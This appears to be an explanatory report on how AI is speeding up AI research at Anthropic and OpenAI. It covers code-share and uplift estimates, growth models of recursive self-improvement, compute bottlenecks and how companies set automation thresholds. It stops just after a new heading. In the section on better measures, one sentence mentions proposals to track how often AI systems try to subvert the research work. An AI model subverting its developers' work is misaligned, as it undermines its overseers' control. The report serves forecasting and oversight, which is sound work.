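| Share of code | Lines written by AI, out of all lines | Over 80% at Anthropic |
| Volume of work | Amount of code, agent time or experiments | 8 times the code per engineer at Anthropic; 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday at OpenAI |
| Uplift per person | How much more someone produces with AI | 4 times, by Anthropic staff's own estimate |
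| Speed of AI progress | How fast the models get better | About twice the earlier pace at Anthropic, by METR's estimate |

### Anthropic's code

In May 2026, Anthropic credited Claude with more than 80% of the code merged into its shared codebase. Before Claude Code came out in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. Anthropic's leaders have also given a figure of 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code. The 80% figure for merged code is probably a little low, because the system that attributes lines to Claude has gaps and people didn't write all of the remaining lines.

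Anthropic's engineers also merged on average 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal opinion, notes that the figure was 2.5 times at the end of 2025 and 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026. Anthropic called the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it counts lines regardless of their quality. The codebase presumably also includes Anthropic's products, and improving those does little to speed up development of the next model.

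Claude has also become more reliable on hard coding tasks. On the most open-ended ones, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like, its success rate rose from about 26% to 76% in the six months to May. A Claude judge counted a session as a success only if Claude clearly did what the user wanted without needing corrections. Staff chose the tasks, so the rate depends partly on what they asked for. It would rise if engineers learned which problems to keep away from Claude, and fall if they trusted it with harder ones. The 50-point gain is probably mostly due to better models, but this isn't a controlled comparison.

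### What "Claude leads 26% of the work" means

In September, Anthropic estimated that Claude "led" about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the method. Anthropic collected about 15,000 model-development tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories, 378 of them at the finest level. Claude investigated how staff did these tasks and how much AI contributed. A separate Claude then rated how automated the tasks were.

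The ratings use a scale from Epoch AI, which has also divided AI research and development into more than sixty tasks. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, through assisting, collaborating and leading to AL5, where AI works entirely on its own. At AL4, AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction and people only supervise. For example, Claude leads when an engineer asks it why a job keeps crashing and reads its report two hours later. It collaborates when the engineer goes through the logs with it and chooses each check. Claude collaborated or worked at a higher level in over 90% of the work, but none of the work reached AL5.

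"Led" describes who did most of the work within a task, not who decided the task was worth doing. Claude could lead every debugging job at Anthropic without ever choosing a research direction.

The percentage also depends on how Anthropic divides and weights the work. If debugging makes up thirty categories and choosing what to train next makes up one, a simple count would give debugging thirty times the weight. The scale also has steps, so a small improvement can move a task from "collaborates" to "leads", and if many tasks were just below that line in February, a modest gain in ability could account for much of the rise from 1% to 26%. Finally, a Claude rated the work of other Claudes using written records, which probably cover an agent's actions much better than they cover a conversation between two researchers.

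Even if the 26% were a share of working hours, it would imply only a modest gain by itself. If people used to spend 26% of their time on these tasks and now spend none, they can do 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as much. Any larger gain has to come from the work that Claude and people share.

### OpenAI's research intern

In autumn 2025, OpenAI set a goal of having an automated research intern by September 2026, and on 6 September it announced that it had succeeded. OpenAI defines the intern as a system that can do clearly specified research under human direction, including some tasks that would take a skilled researcher several days. This definition leaves the choice of problem to people. OpenAI did not name a test that the system had to pass, so outsiders can't check whether it met the goal.

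OpenAI's next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, describes this as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less supervision. The researcher would therefore differ from the intern largely in having the judgement that agents lacked when Kirgis and colleagues gave them open-ended questions.

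By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. An agent-workday is eight hours of an agent running. Before June, agents had run for fewer total hours than people worked. The 3.1 figure measures time rather than output, although Kahn's article describes it as "more than three days of research output" per human day. An agent that spends eight hours on a dead end adds a full workday to the total. Counting agent-workdays can also understate output. When Claude traced Anthropic's crashing jobs in two hours, it used a quarter of an agent-workday to do what would normally take a person two or three days.

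The median member of the research organisation used more than $600 of agent computing a day, and the 90th percentile was more than $7,000. These figures are based on the prices OpenAI charges customers, so its own costs are presumably lower. Because the gap is so wide, a few people running many agents at once may account for much of the 3.1 average, and the typical researcher's day may have changed much less than that average suggests.

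People still make the main research decisions at OpenAI, and agents needed help with the work they were given. In the six months to July, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours required at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up very little of the text that agents produced, but this may understate the agents' influence, since a decision to cancel a training run takes only one sentence.

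OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person in August than at any time since tracking began in January 2025. Some of that increase may be due to OpenAI's computing power, which also grew a lot over the period. OpenAI expects overall progress to speed up less than measures like this one, because as agents take over the easy parts of research, people spend more of their time on the parts that are hardest to automate.

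### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, gives the effect of speeding up only part of a process. If *p* is the share of the original time that the faster part took, and *s* is how many times faster that part becomes, the whole process speeds up by

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a project takes 100 days, and AI makes 80 days of that work ten times faster. Those 80 days shrink to 8 and the other 20 stay the same, so the project takes 28 days, which is only about 3.6 times faster overall.

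| Speedup of the 80% | Days for the project | Speedup of the whole |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 60 | 1.7 times |
| 10 times | 28 | 3.6 times |
| 100 times | 20.8 | 4.8 times |
| Unlimited | 20 | 5 times |

Anthropic has already run into this limit, because its engineers can't review code as fast as Claude writes it. It now has Claude review every proposed change as well.

In this formula, *p* is a share of time, so Anthropic's 80% of code shouldn't be used for it. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, making their coding ten times faster would speed up their work by only 1.8 times, and even instant coding would at most double their speed.

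But that calculation assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work, and Anthropic's figures suggest that they don't. If the mix were fixed, doubling total output would double the code, but Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much, so they must be writing much more code for each idea or experiment than they used to.

Kwa therefore uses a standard economic model in which people can produce more code without producing more of everything else, but get less and less from each extra line. If code output rises by a factor *M*, and researchers spent a share *β* of their time coding before AI, the uplift is

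U = M^β

With *M* = 8 and *β* = 0.5, this gives about 2.8. Kwa also varied how well extra code substitutes for other work, and the result hardly changed across a wide range of assumptions.

The bigger uncertainty is whether a line of code does as much as it did in 2024, since AI may use more lines to do the same job. In a METR trial from early 2025, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as much code on tasks where they could use AI. If 8 times as many lines are equivalent to only 4.4 times as much 2024 code, the uplift falls to about 2.

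People also ask AI for code they would never have written themselves, and that code is usually worth less. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had argued earlier that for this reason AI could write 90% of the code and still less than double engineers' productivity. For example, Anthropic reports that in April Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. The fixes were useful, but Anthropic had put them off for a long time, so they were probably worth much less to it than four years of an engineer's work on something urgent.

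Allowing for such effects, Kwa's central guess is that coding agents gave Anthropic's researchers an uplift of about 2.5 times. Others at METR disagree with the assumptions behind this guess, one of which is that researchers divide their time to best advance their research. Some may instead be coding more because they now enjoy it more.

### How much staff think AI helps them

In a March 2026 Anthropic survey of 130 people on its research teams, the median respondent estimated that they produced about 4 times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would without any AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic found this plausible but expected the true figure to be "somewhat lower", since many respondents may not have thought carefully about biases or what the question meant.

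The meaning of the question makes a large difference. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* distinguishes several meanings of a fourfold uplift. It could mean that AI helps as much as having everyone work four times faster, or as much as having four times as many staff. The second is worth much less, because some steps can't start until others finish, no matter how many people there are. It could also mean that last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI. This claim is weaker still, because last week's work includes things people did only because AI made them quick.

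Redwood Research's own guess, using the first meaning, was about 1.55 times. It had no access to Anthropic's data and stressed that it had little confidence in the number. It mainly objected that Anthropic had published a dramatic figure without explaining what the question was or how seriously to take the answers. The wording Anthropic gave in June partly addresses this, because it restricts the comparison to projects people would have done anyway. But within those projects, people can still add charts, checks and tools they would once have skipped.

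There is also direct evidence that people misjudge how much AI helps them. In a trial from early 2025, METR randomly assigned experienced open-source developers to do some tasks with AI and others without. The developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower.

That result involved much weaker models and developers with little practice in using them, so it doesn't show that Anthropic's staff were off by the same amount. When METR tried to repeat the experiment, 30% to 50% of the developers said they were holding back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. METR (2026) concluded that its newer estimate was probably too low, because the missing tasks were likely the ones where AI helped most.

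Self-reports also differ depending on whether people think about speed or value. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents reported a median gain of 3 times in speed, but only 1.4 to 2 times in the value of their work. If Anthropic's staff were thinking of speed when they reported a gain of 4 times, and the same ratio applies to them, their gain in value would be 1.9 to 2.7 times. METR's own employees gave lower answers than any other group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial. METR (2026) had also criticised a different staff survey, in Anthropic's February risk report, for its sample size, framing and coarse questions.

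Together, these estimates put the uplift at Anthropic in spring 2026 between 1.5 and 3 times, but nobody has measured it directly.

### From uplift to faster progress

Faster researchers don't make models improve equally fast, because experiments also need chips and because some progress comes simply from larger training runs. Redwood Research offers a rough conversion. If people work *L* times faster and have *C* times as much experimental compute, research speeds up by

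R = L^0.55 × C^0.45

Redwood Research then assumes that research accounts for two thirds of AI progress and larger training runs for the rest. If training runs keep growing at the same rate as before, overall progress speeds up by

P = (2/3)R + 1/3

With no extra compute for experiments, the estimates of uplift translate as follows:

| Uplift per person | Speedup of research | Speedup of AI progress |
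|---|---|---|
| 1.55 (Redwood Research) | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 2.5 (Kwa) | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 4 (Anthropic staff) | 2.1 | 1.8 |

The exponents are guesses, and Redwood Research considers anything from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible for labour. With those values, a fourfold uplift would speed up progress by 1.3 to 2.1 times. Anthropic believes progress is much less sensitive to uplift, and estimated that doubling the pace would take roughly ten times the uplift it had observed. Redwood Research doubts that estimate.

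METR measured how fast Anthropic's models were improving, using Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Its staff spent eleven weeks on the assessment, with access to internal data and about fifteen interviews. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers, and ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other choices of analysis.

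METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, but thought that other factors had probably played a larger role in late 2025. The estimate applies mainly to tasks with clear answers, the kind on which agents have consistently done best. Globaia notes in its summary that most of AI's contribution came from helping researchers, not from agents working alone.

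Anthropic's estimate was similar. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and called a higher figure plausible.

Redwood Research's formula, used in reverse, gives the uplift that METR's numbers imply. If progress is twice as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has made it 1.8 times as fast, which would take an uplift of about 4.2. Starting from METR's lower estimate of 1.4, the uplift would be only about 2, which fits Kwa's estimate fairly well. The higher figure would mean that uplift had grown a lot since spring, that Anthropic's staff had been about right, or that the formula is wrong. The benchmarks may also exaggerate how much the models have improved.

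### Proposals for better measures

Several proposals would narrow these ranges. Redwood Research wants a third party to survey employees who understand the different meanings of uplift, even if they aren't a representative sample. Kwa suggests that Anthropic measure how its researchers divide their time and how much of the new code is useful. Other researchers outside the companies have proposed tracking how much of the research budget goes to computing instead of people, and how often AI systems try to subvert the work. Anthropic plans to let independent evaluators from several organisations work inside the company and monitor figures such as the 26%.

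Anthropic and OpenAI have also begun to publish their models' pretraining loss, which is a model's prediction error after its first long phase of training. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) released Anthropic's record a month after OpenAI released its own. Companies can't easily improve this measure just by writing more code or running more agents. But it leaves out what a model learns in later reinforcement learning, and a faster fall in loss wouldn't show whether AI, extra chips or better human ideas had caused it.

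More data may not end the disagreement either. Toner and colleagues found that experts who expect AI research to accelerate and those who expect it to level off make different assumptions about how the research works, so both groups could see the same figures and keep their forecasts.

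## Why designing a successor could make progress accelerate

Whether AI progress accelerates depends on how much more research a better model would do, and how much further progress that research would bring.

As long as people do the research, its pace depends on the number of researchers. Releasing a better model doesn't give a company more researchers, and a new researcher takes years to train. That would change if AI did all the research, including the design of the next model. More efficient software would let the same chips run more copies of an AI researcher, and a more capable model would make each copy better at the job. Every improvement would add to the research going into the next one, which is why people treat designing a successor as a threshold.

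Designing a successor doesn't guarantee faster progress, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last. Good treated an intelligence explosion as certain once machines could design better machines. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, show that it may not happen if the difficulty of finding new ideas rises fast enough, or if research runs short of something AI can't supply.

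### A simple growth model

Let *A* be the quality of a company's software, measured by how little computing it needs to reach a given level of performance. If *A* doubles, the company can train an equally good model with half the computing. Let *R* be research effort. The speed at which *A* rises is

dA/dt = A^(1−b) × R^c

Here *b* describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If *b* is 0, the same effort always brings the same percentage improvement. If *b* is 1, software that is twice as good takes twice as long to improve by another 1% with the same effort. The exponent *c* describes how much the pace of improvement increases with more effort. If *c* is 1, doubling the effort doubles the pace, and if *c* is below 1, the pace less than doubles.

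With a fixed number of human researchers and *b* = 1, each doubling of *A* takes twice as long as the last. Now suppose AI does all the research, on a fixed stock of chips. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers, so *R* rises in proportion to *A*. Replacing *R* with *A* and dividing by *A* gives the growth rate:

(dA/dt) / A = A^(c−b)

The growth rate rises with *A* only if *c* is larger than *b*, or in other words if *c/b* exceeds 1. Each doubling takes 2^(b−c) times as long as the one before. With *b* = 1 and *c* = 1.2, that factor is 0.87, and with *c* = 0.7 it is 1.23. (A value of *c* above 1 is possible here because *R* counts only the number of AI researchers, and better software also makes each of them more capable.) If the first doubling takes 12 months, the next nine go like this:

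| c (with b = 1) | 2nd doubling | 6th doubling | 10th doubling | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 10.4 months | 6 months | 3.4 months | 5.8 years |
| 1.0 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 0.7 | 14.8 months | 34 months | 78 months | 30 years |

A company could therefore automate its research completely and still see progress slow down. But at *c* = 1.2, the doublings become so short that *A* would become infinite in less than eight years. Real software has limits, so this would not happen. The formula is more useful for predicting whether progress would speed up or slow down at first than where it would end.

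### Estimates of the returns to research

A software intelligence explosion is an acceleration in AI progress driven by better software alone, with the stock of chips held fixed. In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, a report for the research organisation Forethought, Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth (2025) asked whether *c/b* is above 1. Based on how much past research effort had improved software, they concluded that the returns to software research could be high enough for such an explosion once AI does all the research. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, consider this kind of evidence imperfect and mixed.

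The ratio can be worked out from two growth rates. If software improves at a steady rate while research effort grows, the extra effort must be just enough to offset the greater difficulty of finding ideas. This gives

c/b = (growth rate of A) / (growth rate of R)

Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that the efficiency of AI software tripled each year. Research staff and chips also roughly tripled each year, so *c/b* is 1, the line between acceleration and slowdown. But other estimates of the yearly gain in efficiency range from 1.5 times, for the first phase of training on small models, to 10 times, for all of a developer's methods together. With the same growth in effort, *c/b* could be from about 0.4 to 2.1. We therefore can't tell from the historical record whether progress at a fully automated company would accelerate or slow down.

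### The 15% threshold

The simple model starts from full automation. Cunningham and colleagues also ask whether progress could already sustain its own acceleration while people still do much of the work. Their condition is

(c/b) × u × 6.5 > 1

The new quantity, *u*, is the proportional increase in research effort from a model that scores one point higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The 6.5 is the number of ECI points a model gains when its software becomes about 2.7 times as efficient. If *c/b* is 1, the condition holds when *u* is above 1/6.5, or about 0.154. That means one more ECI point, roughly the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, would have to increase research effort by more than about 15%.

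Cunningham and colleagues put the actual increase at about 9%. Anthropic's staff had reported producing four times as much with AI, and Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the company's leading model when Claude Code came out in February 2025. Spread evenly over those 16 points, a fourfold gain is

ln 4 / 16 = 0.087

Staff would have needed to become about 12 times as productive to reach the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very probably too high. With Kwa's estimate of 2.5 times, *u* would be only 0.057. The calculation also treats a gain in people's output as an equal gain in research effort, although research also needs chips.

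At 0.087, doubling software efficiency raises research effort by about 48%, compared with 100% in the simple model. The feedback loop therefore exists but is too weak to make progress accelerate unless outside inputs, such as chips and staff, also grow.

This conclusion is less secure than it looks, because 0.087 is an average over more than a year. If AI had added nothing over the first 8 points and everything over the last 8, the recent value would be 0.17, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues do think the value has been rising. The threshold itself also depends on how fast software has been improving:

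| Yearly gain in software efficiency | c/b | Threshold for u |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 0.83 | 0.18 |
| 3 times | 1.0 | 0.154 |
| 3.5 times | 1.14 | 0.135 |
| 10 times | 2.1 | 0.073 |

With the highest estimate, 0.087 would already be enough. But research effort may also be growing faster than the table assumes, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run coding agents internally had grown 100-fold in six months. Given the 9% figure, a reasonable best guess is therefore that AI progress is not yet self-sustaining, but it could be.

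### Adding experimental taste

In that calculation, a better model helps because each hour of AI thinking produces more research. Jaffe and Sherburn add that a model with better experimental taste also gets more out of each hour of experiments. On TasteVal, the compute multiplier has doubled with every 4.6 ECI points since December 2025, compared with every 15.7 points before. At the recent rate, the natural log of the multiplier rises by ln 2 / 4.6, or 0.151, per ECI point.

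Let *e* be the share of research spending that goes on experiments directed by AI, and *k* the share that goes on running AI researchers. Let *γ* be the proportional gain in the value of AI thinking from one more ECI point, which Cunningham and colleagues put between 0.15 and 0.3. With the two benefits together, the condition becomes

0.151e + γk > 0.154

If no money goes to human researchers, *e* and *k* add up to 1, and progress keeps accelerating on its own for almost any split between them as long as *γ* is above about 0.21. Most of the estimated range for *γ* is above that threshold.

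Spending on people adds nothing to the left-hand side, which is why the result needs near-full automation. This example uses a *γ* of 0.25 and keeps the same ratio of experiments to AI researchers throughout:

| Spending on people | On experiments | On AI researchers | Left-hand side | Above 0.154? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70% | 30% | 0.18 | Yes |
| 10% | 63% | 27% | 0.16 | Yes |
| 33% | 47% | 20% | 0.12 | No |

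Here the loop sustains itself only if people account for less than about 15% of the spending. Jaffe and Sherburn found that with a third of spending on people, the loop works only in the upper half of the range for *γ*, and not at all if experiments take more than about 30% of the budget. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay is around a third of the cost of developing a model. At a company with a budget like that, the loop would not sustain itself even with the gain from taste.

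The 0.151 is also uncertain. Its 95% interval runs from a doubling every 3.1 ECI points to one every 8.8. At the slow end, 0.151 becomes 0.079, and even the fully automated company in the example falls below the threshold, at 0.13. The calculation also assumes that taste improves as fast in developing the largest models as it did on eight problems that each needed only one chip.

### What this does to a forecast

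Jaffe and Sherburn put the same 4.6 points into the AI Futures Model, a forecasting model by the AI Futures Project that simulates the future many times under different assumptions. Some simulations produce a "taste-only singularity", in which AI's contribution to research doubles faster and faster through better taste alone. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the model's creators, had assumed in August 2026 that taste would double about every 8 ECI points.

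| | Kokotajlo's assumptions | With TasteVal's rate |
|---|---|---|
| Simulations with a taste-only singularity | 51% | 88% |
| Median arrival of superintelligence | 2030.5 | 2028.9 |
| Chance of superintelligence before 2030 | 46% | 69% |

Changing this one number moves the median arrival of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, from mid-2030 to late 2028. Jaffe and Sherburn call this a naive extrapolation and don't present it as their forecast. It assumes that the parts of taste TasteVal leaves out, such as choosing problems, improve as fast as the parts it measures. Hall and Myers found that the newest models mostly failed to pick better questions, which is a reason to doubt that assumption. The interval of 3.1 to 8.8 also includes Kokotajlo's original 8, so the data are compatible with no change to the forecast.

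The exercise is still useful because it shows how much such forecasts depend on how fast taste improves. Before TasteVal, forecasters had to set that rate by judgement.

### Experiments need chips

If the supply of chips is fixed, a company with a million AI researchers may have most of them waiting to run experiments. Whether this stops an intelligence explosion depends on how well thinking can replace experiments, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, *σ*. If *σ* is above 1, enough thinking can make up for a shortage of chips, while if it is below 1, the shortage eventually limits the pace of research, no matter how many AI researchers there are.

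The table uses invented numbers for a company whose chips stay the same while its AI workforce grows. At the start, thinking and experiments matter equally:

| AI researchers | Research effort if σ = 2 | Research effort if σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 4.3 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 30 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 266 | 2.0 |

Whitfill and Wu show that if *σ* is above 1, the condition is the same as in the simple growth model. If *σ* is below 1, progress can explode only if ideas get easier to find as software improves, meaning *b* is negative. They consider this implausible, because human researchers alone would then have been enough to cause an explosion.

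They tried to estimate *σ* from the behaviour of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Chips became much cheaper relative to staff over this period. If companies responded by using far more computing per employee, computing and staff are probably good substitutes. This method gave an estimate of 2.58.

But researchers may need experiments close in size to the company's largest models, and those models have grown much larger. Whitfill and Wu also counted how many experiments of that size a company could afford. The cost of each experiment rose faster than wages, even though computing got cheaper. By this measure, *σ* was about zero, so more thinking would achieve almost nothing without more experiments.

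The data can't show which figure is right. There are only 27 observations, one per company and year, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that research always used a third as much computing as training. That assumption fixes the number of large experiments a company can run, and they warn that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate is also sensitive to how they calculated the cost of computing. A different method lowered it from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the threshold of 1.

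The best reply to this objection is that good researchers need fewer and smaller experiments. If a test at a thousandth of full size is informative enough, a company can run a thousand of them for the price of one full-size experiment. In Whitfill and Wu's model, a one-off gain like this raises the cap but doesn't remove it. To remove it, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at predicting the results of large experiments from small ones, an ability that TasteVal didn't test.

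Some improvements may be useless without more chips. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that better training methods have helped large models much more than small ones. If this is always true, progress with a fixed stock of chips will eventually stall, because there will be no larger models for new methods to improve. But companies may have found methods that favor large models because they were planning ever larger training runs. If they could no longer get more chips, they would have a strong reason to look for methods that improve models without additional chips.

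The world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold each year, and better models bring in revenue and investment that pay for more chips. This second feedback loop could support acceleration even if better software alone couldn't. It is slower, though, because it requires building factories, power plants and data centres, which people can oppose. Local opposition stopped at least 20 data centre projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026.

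### Harder ideas and duplicated work

Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that the case for rapid self-improvement rests on growth assumptions without enough support. The history of technology partly supports this argument. In fields from farming to semiconductors, maintaining a steady rate of improvement has taken more and more research.

But the growth model already allows for this, since harder ideas mean a larger *b*. Harder ideas rule out acceleration only if the difficulty rises faster than an AI workforce can offset it. Thorstad is right that nobody has established that *c/b* is above 1, but nobody has established that it is below 1 either, since estimates fall on both sides of 1.

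Extra researchers may also help less than the model assumes. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) contrasts research with ordinary production. A factory owner who doubles every input can at least double output by making more of the same goods, but two research teams that make the same discovery produce hardly more than one team would.

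AI researchers are especially prone to duplicating each other's work, because copies of one model are likely to have similar ideas. When Anthropic's weak-to-strong agents started without hints, for example, they soon concentrated on a few kinds of method. In the growth model, duplicated work lowers *c*. A thousand copies working for a day may also achieve much less than one copy working for a thousand days, since many experiments depend on the results of earlier ones. Making each AI researcher faster or more capable would avoid some of this loss, so acceleration probably depends more on better AI researchers than on more of them.

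### One remaining human step

Suppose AI does everything except one step, such as choosing which results to trust. Amdahl's law implies that this step limits the whole process. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a formula for the limit when human researchers can move to the tasks that AI can't do. If *L* is the research capacity of the human workforce, *α* the share of tasks that AI can do, and *s* how easily more work on one task can make up for less on another, then even unlimited AI labour can't raise research capacity above

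L / (1 − α)^(1/(1−s))

The table gives this limit as a multiple of what people could do alone:

| Share of tasks AI can do | Limit if no task can replace another (s = 0) | Limit if s = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 4 |
| 90% | 10 | 100 |
| 99% | 100 | 10,000 |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

A human step therefore prevents unlimited acceleration but still allows a very large speedup. At 99%, even the stricter column permits a hundred times as much research. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, likewise finds that AI's effect on a field depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are.

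The formula assumes that everyone can switch to the remaining tasks, which is optimistic. An engineer who no longer has to write code won't necessarily be good at choosing research directions. And if the last human step is a decision by three executives, adding a hundred people won't speed it up. The limit could then be far lower than in the table, at least until the company lets AI make those decisions too.

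### Low-hanging fruit

Most of the improvements agents have found so far are adjustments and combinations of known methods. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare this to picking apples with a robot that is fast but short. People can reach the whole tree, while the robot reaches only a share *λ* of the apples. The share still on the tree is

λe^(−hx − ry) + (1 − λ)e^(−hx)

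where *x* and *y* are the amounts spent on people and robots, and *h* and *r* are the rates at which they find apples. Spending more on robots shrinks only the first term.

Suppose a robot can reach 60% of the apples in an orchard and picks those in a week, while a person picks a tenth of the remaining apples each month. Working alone, the person would pass the robot's total in the ninth month. A company would use the robot first and people afterwards. Progress would jump once and then return to the human pace until someone built a robot that could reach higher apples.

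Cunningham and Shetty found that agents' improvements looked like this in early 2026. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent work for two days on code that trains a small language model. It tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that helped, which together reduced training time by around 11%. In the NanoGPT speedrun, two AI contributions cut training time by about 1.2% and 0.9%, whereas Muon, a training method that people invented during the contest, had cut it by 21%. The comparison favors Muon a little, because it arrived in 2024, when there was still much more time to save.

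Running an agent twice doesn't give twice the benefit. Cunningham and Shetty estimated that agents could improve well-studied code by as much as a professional would in a week before getting stuck. In another passage, they put the figure at a month.

Self-improvement could still accelerate in this model, because the robot grows by eating the apples. Suppose one generation picks 10 apples, which make the next tall enough to reach 12 more. At the same rate, the generation after that could reach about 14, and the gains would keep growing. If the second generation instead reached only 8 new apples, the third 6.4, and so on, the total would never exceed 50. Which of these happens depends on how many apples hang just above the robot's current reach and how much it grows from each one.

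TasteVal offers some evidence that many easy improvements remained, since its models became much more efficient without inventing a new method. AI's abilities have also grown faster than the examples from early 2026 might suggest. Cunningham and Shetty quoted the mathematician Terence Tao, who said that AI was solving the easiest of a long list of open problems. GPT-6 Astra has since helped solve long-standing ones, but no proof checker can confirm that a new training method will work at full scale.

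Uneven abilities could also produce what Cunningham and colleagues call growth spurts. If AI can improve only the part of the software that accounts for half of the computation, it can at most double overall efficiency. Progress may accelerate while AI makes that part more efficient, then stall because the rest still needs as much computation as before. A few months of accelerating progress would therefore be weak evidence that the acceleration will last.

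### Lossy self-improvement

In *Lossy self-improvement*, an essay on Interconnects, Nathan Lambert accepts that models are becoming central to the development of new models, but predicts that friction will keep progress closer to linear than exponential. Lambert's first concern is that agents are good at improving one number, while the best researchers have to improve many things at once. In post-training, Lambert argues, over 90% of the difficulty is getting the last 1% to 3% of performance without damaging the model's other abilities. Automated machine learning attracted similar excitement when Lambert was a doctoral student, but it never changed researchers' jobs.

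Lambert also expects a limit to how many agents a company can use well. A typical researcher can direct three or four agents, and some can direct 30 or 40, but few could come up with 300 useful tasks a day. However good the models become, people will still compete for chips, and leaders will be reluctant to hand billions of dollars' worth of computing to an automated process.

The point about coordination is weaker if models can assign the tasks themselves, though Lambert expects them to run into the same limit. The point about resources depends on what companies choose to do, and a company that thought its competitors were about to pull ahead might well give its agents more chips. The first concern is the most serious, because agents did well on TasteVal, which has a single score, and badly on the open-ended papers.

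Friction doesn't necessarily prevent acceleration, however. In the growth model, it lowers *c*, the amount by which better software raises research effort. To prevent acceleration, it would have to lower *c* enough to bring the whole loop below the threshold, and Lambert doesn't estimate how large the friction is.

Whether progress looks linear also depends on the scale. A model gains 6.5 ECI points each time its software becomes about 2.7 times as efficient, so a straight line on the ECI corresponds to exponential growth in efficiency. Lambert could therefore be right that benchmark scores rise in a straight line, even if the software is improving exponentially.

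### A sharp threshold or a gradual rise

Mathematically, progress speeds up when *c* is above *b* and slows down when *c* is below *b*, but a company crossing this threshold might not notice. Suppose *b* is 1 and the first doubling takes 12 months. The second takes 11.6 months if *c* is 1.05 and 12.4 months if *c* is 0.95. No existing measure of AI progress is precise enough to tell these apart.

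Progress could also become much faster before reaching the threshold. Suppose *c/b* is 1 and the company keeps adding chips and staff at a steady rate. Let *m* be the strength of the feedback, so that doubling the efficiency of the software multiplies research effort by 2^m. Software then eventually improves 1/(1 − m) times as fast as it would without any feedback:

| Strength of feedback (m) | Eventual speed of progress |
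|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.56 (from the 9% estimate) | 2.3 |
| 0.8 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 1 or more | No steady speed; progress keeps accelerating |

These speeds would take several doublings to reach, assuming the supply of chips and staff keeps growing. But they make the point at which AI first designs a complete successor seem less of a turning point. If models gradually take over more of the research, *m* rises gradually, and progress might already be several times faster by the time they take over the last human step.

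The last few tasks to be automated could still matter more than earlier ones. Increasing the share of automated tasks from 90% to 99% raises the limit on research progress at least tenfold, and so does going from 99% to 99.9%. If the final tasks are hard to automate, progress may stay near such a limit for years. If one new model can do all of them, progress could speed up abruptly.

Even if progress accelerated, people outside the AI companies might not see it at first. Cunningham and colleagues think near-term acceleration is more likely to be narrow, affecting software, mathematics and other work that a computer can easily check. AI could rapidly get better at improving AI while its effect on the rest of the economy grew no faster than before.

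## How companies define the threshold and judge whether they have reached it

Acceleration may begin gradually and inside a company, so a developer has to decide beforehand what would count as a warning. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a policy that sets thresholds for automated AI research and lists the safeguards that should follow. Each company also decides for itself whether it has reached its thresholds, and outside reviewers can disagree but can't overrule the company.

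### Why the thresholds exist

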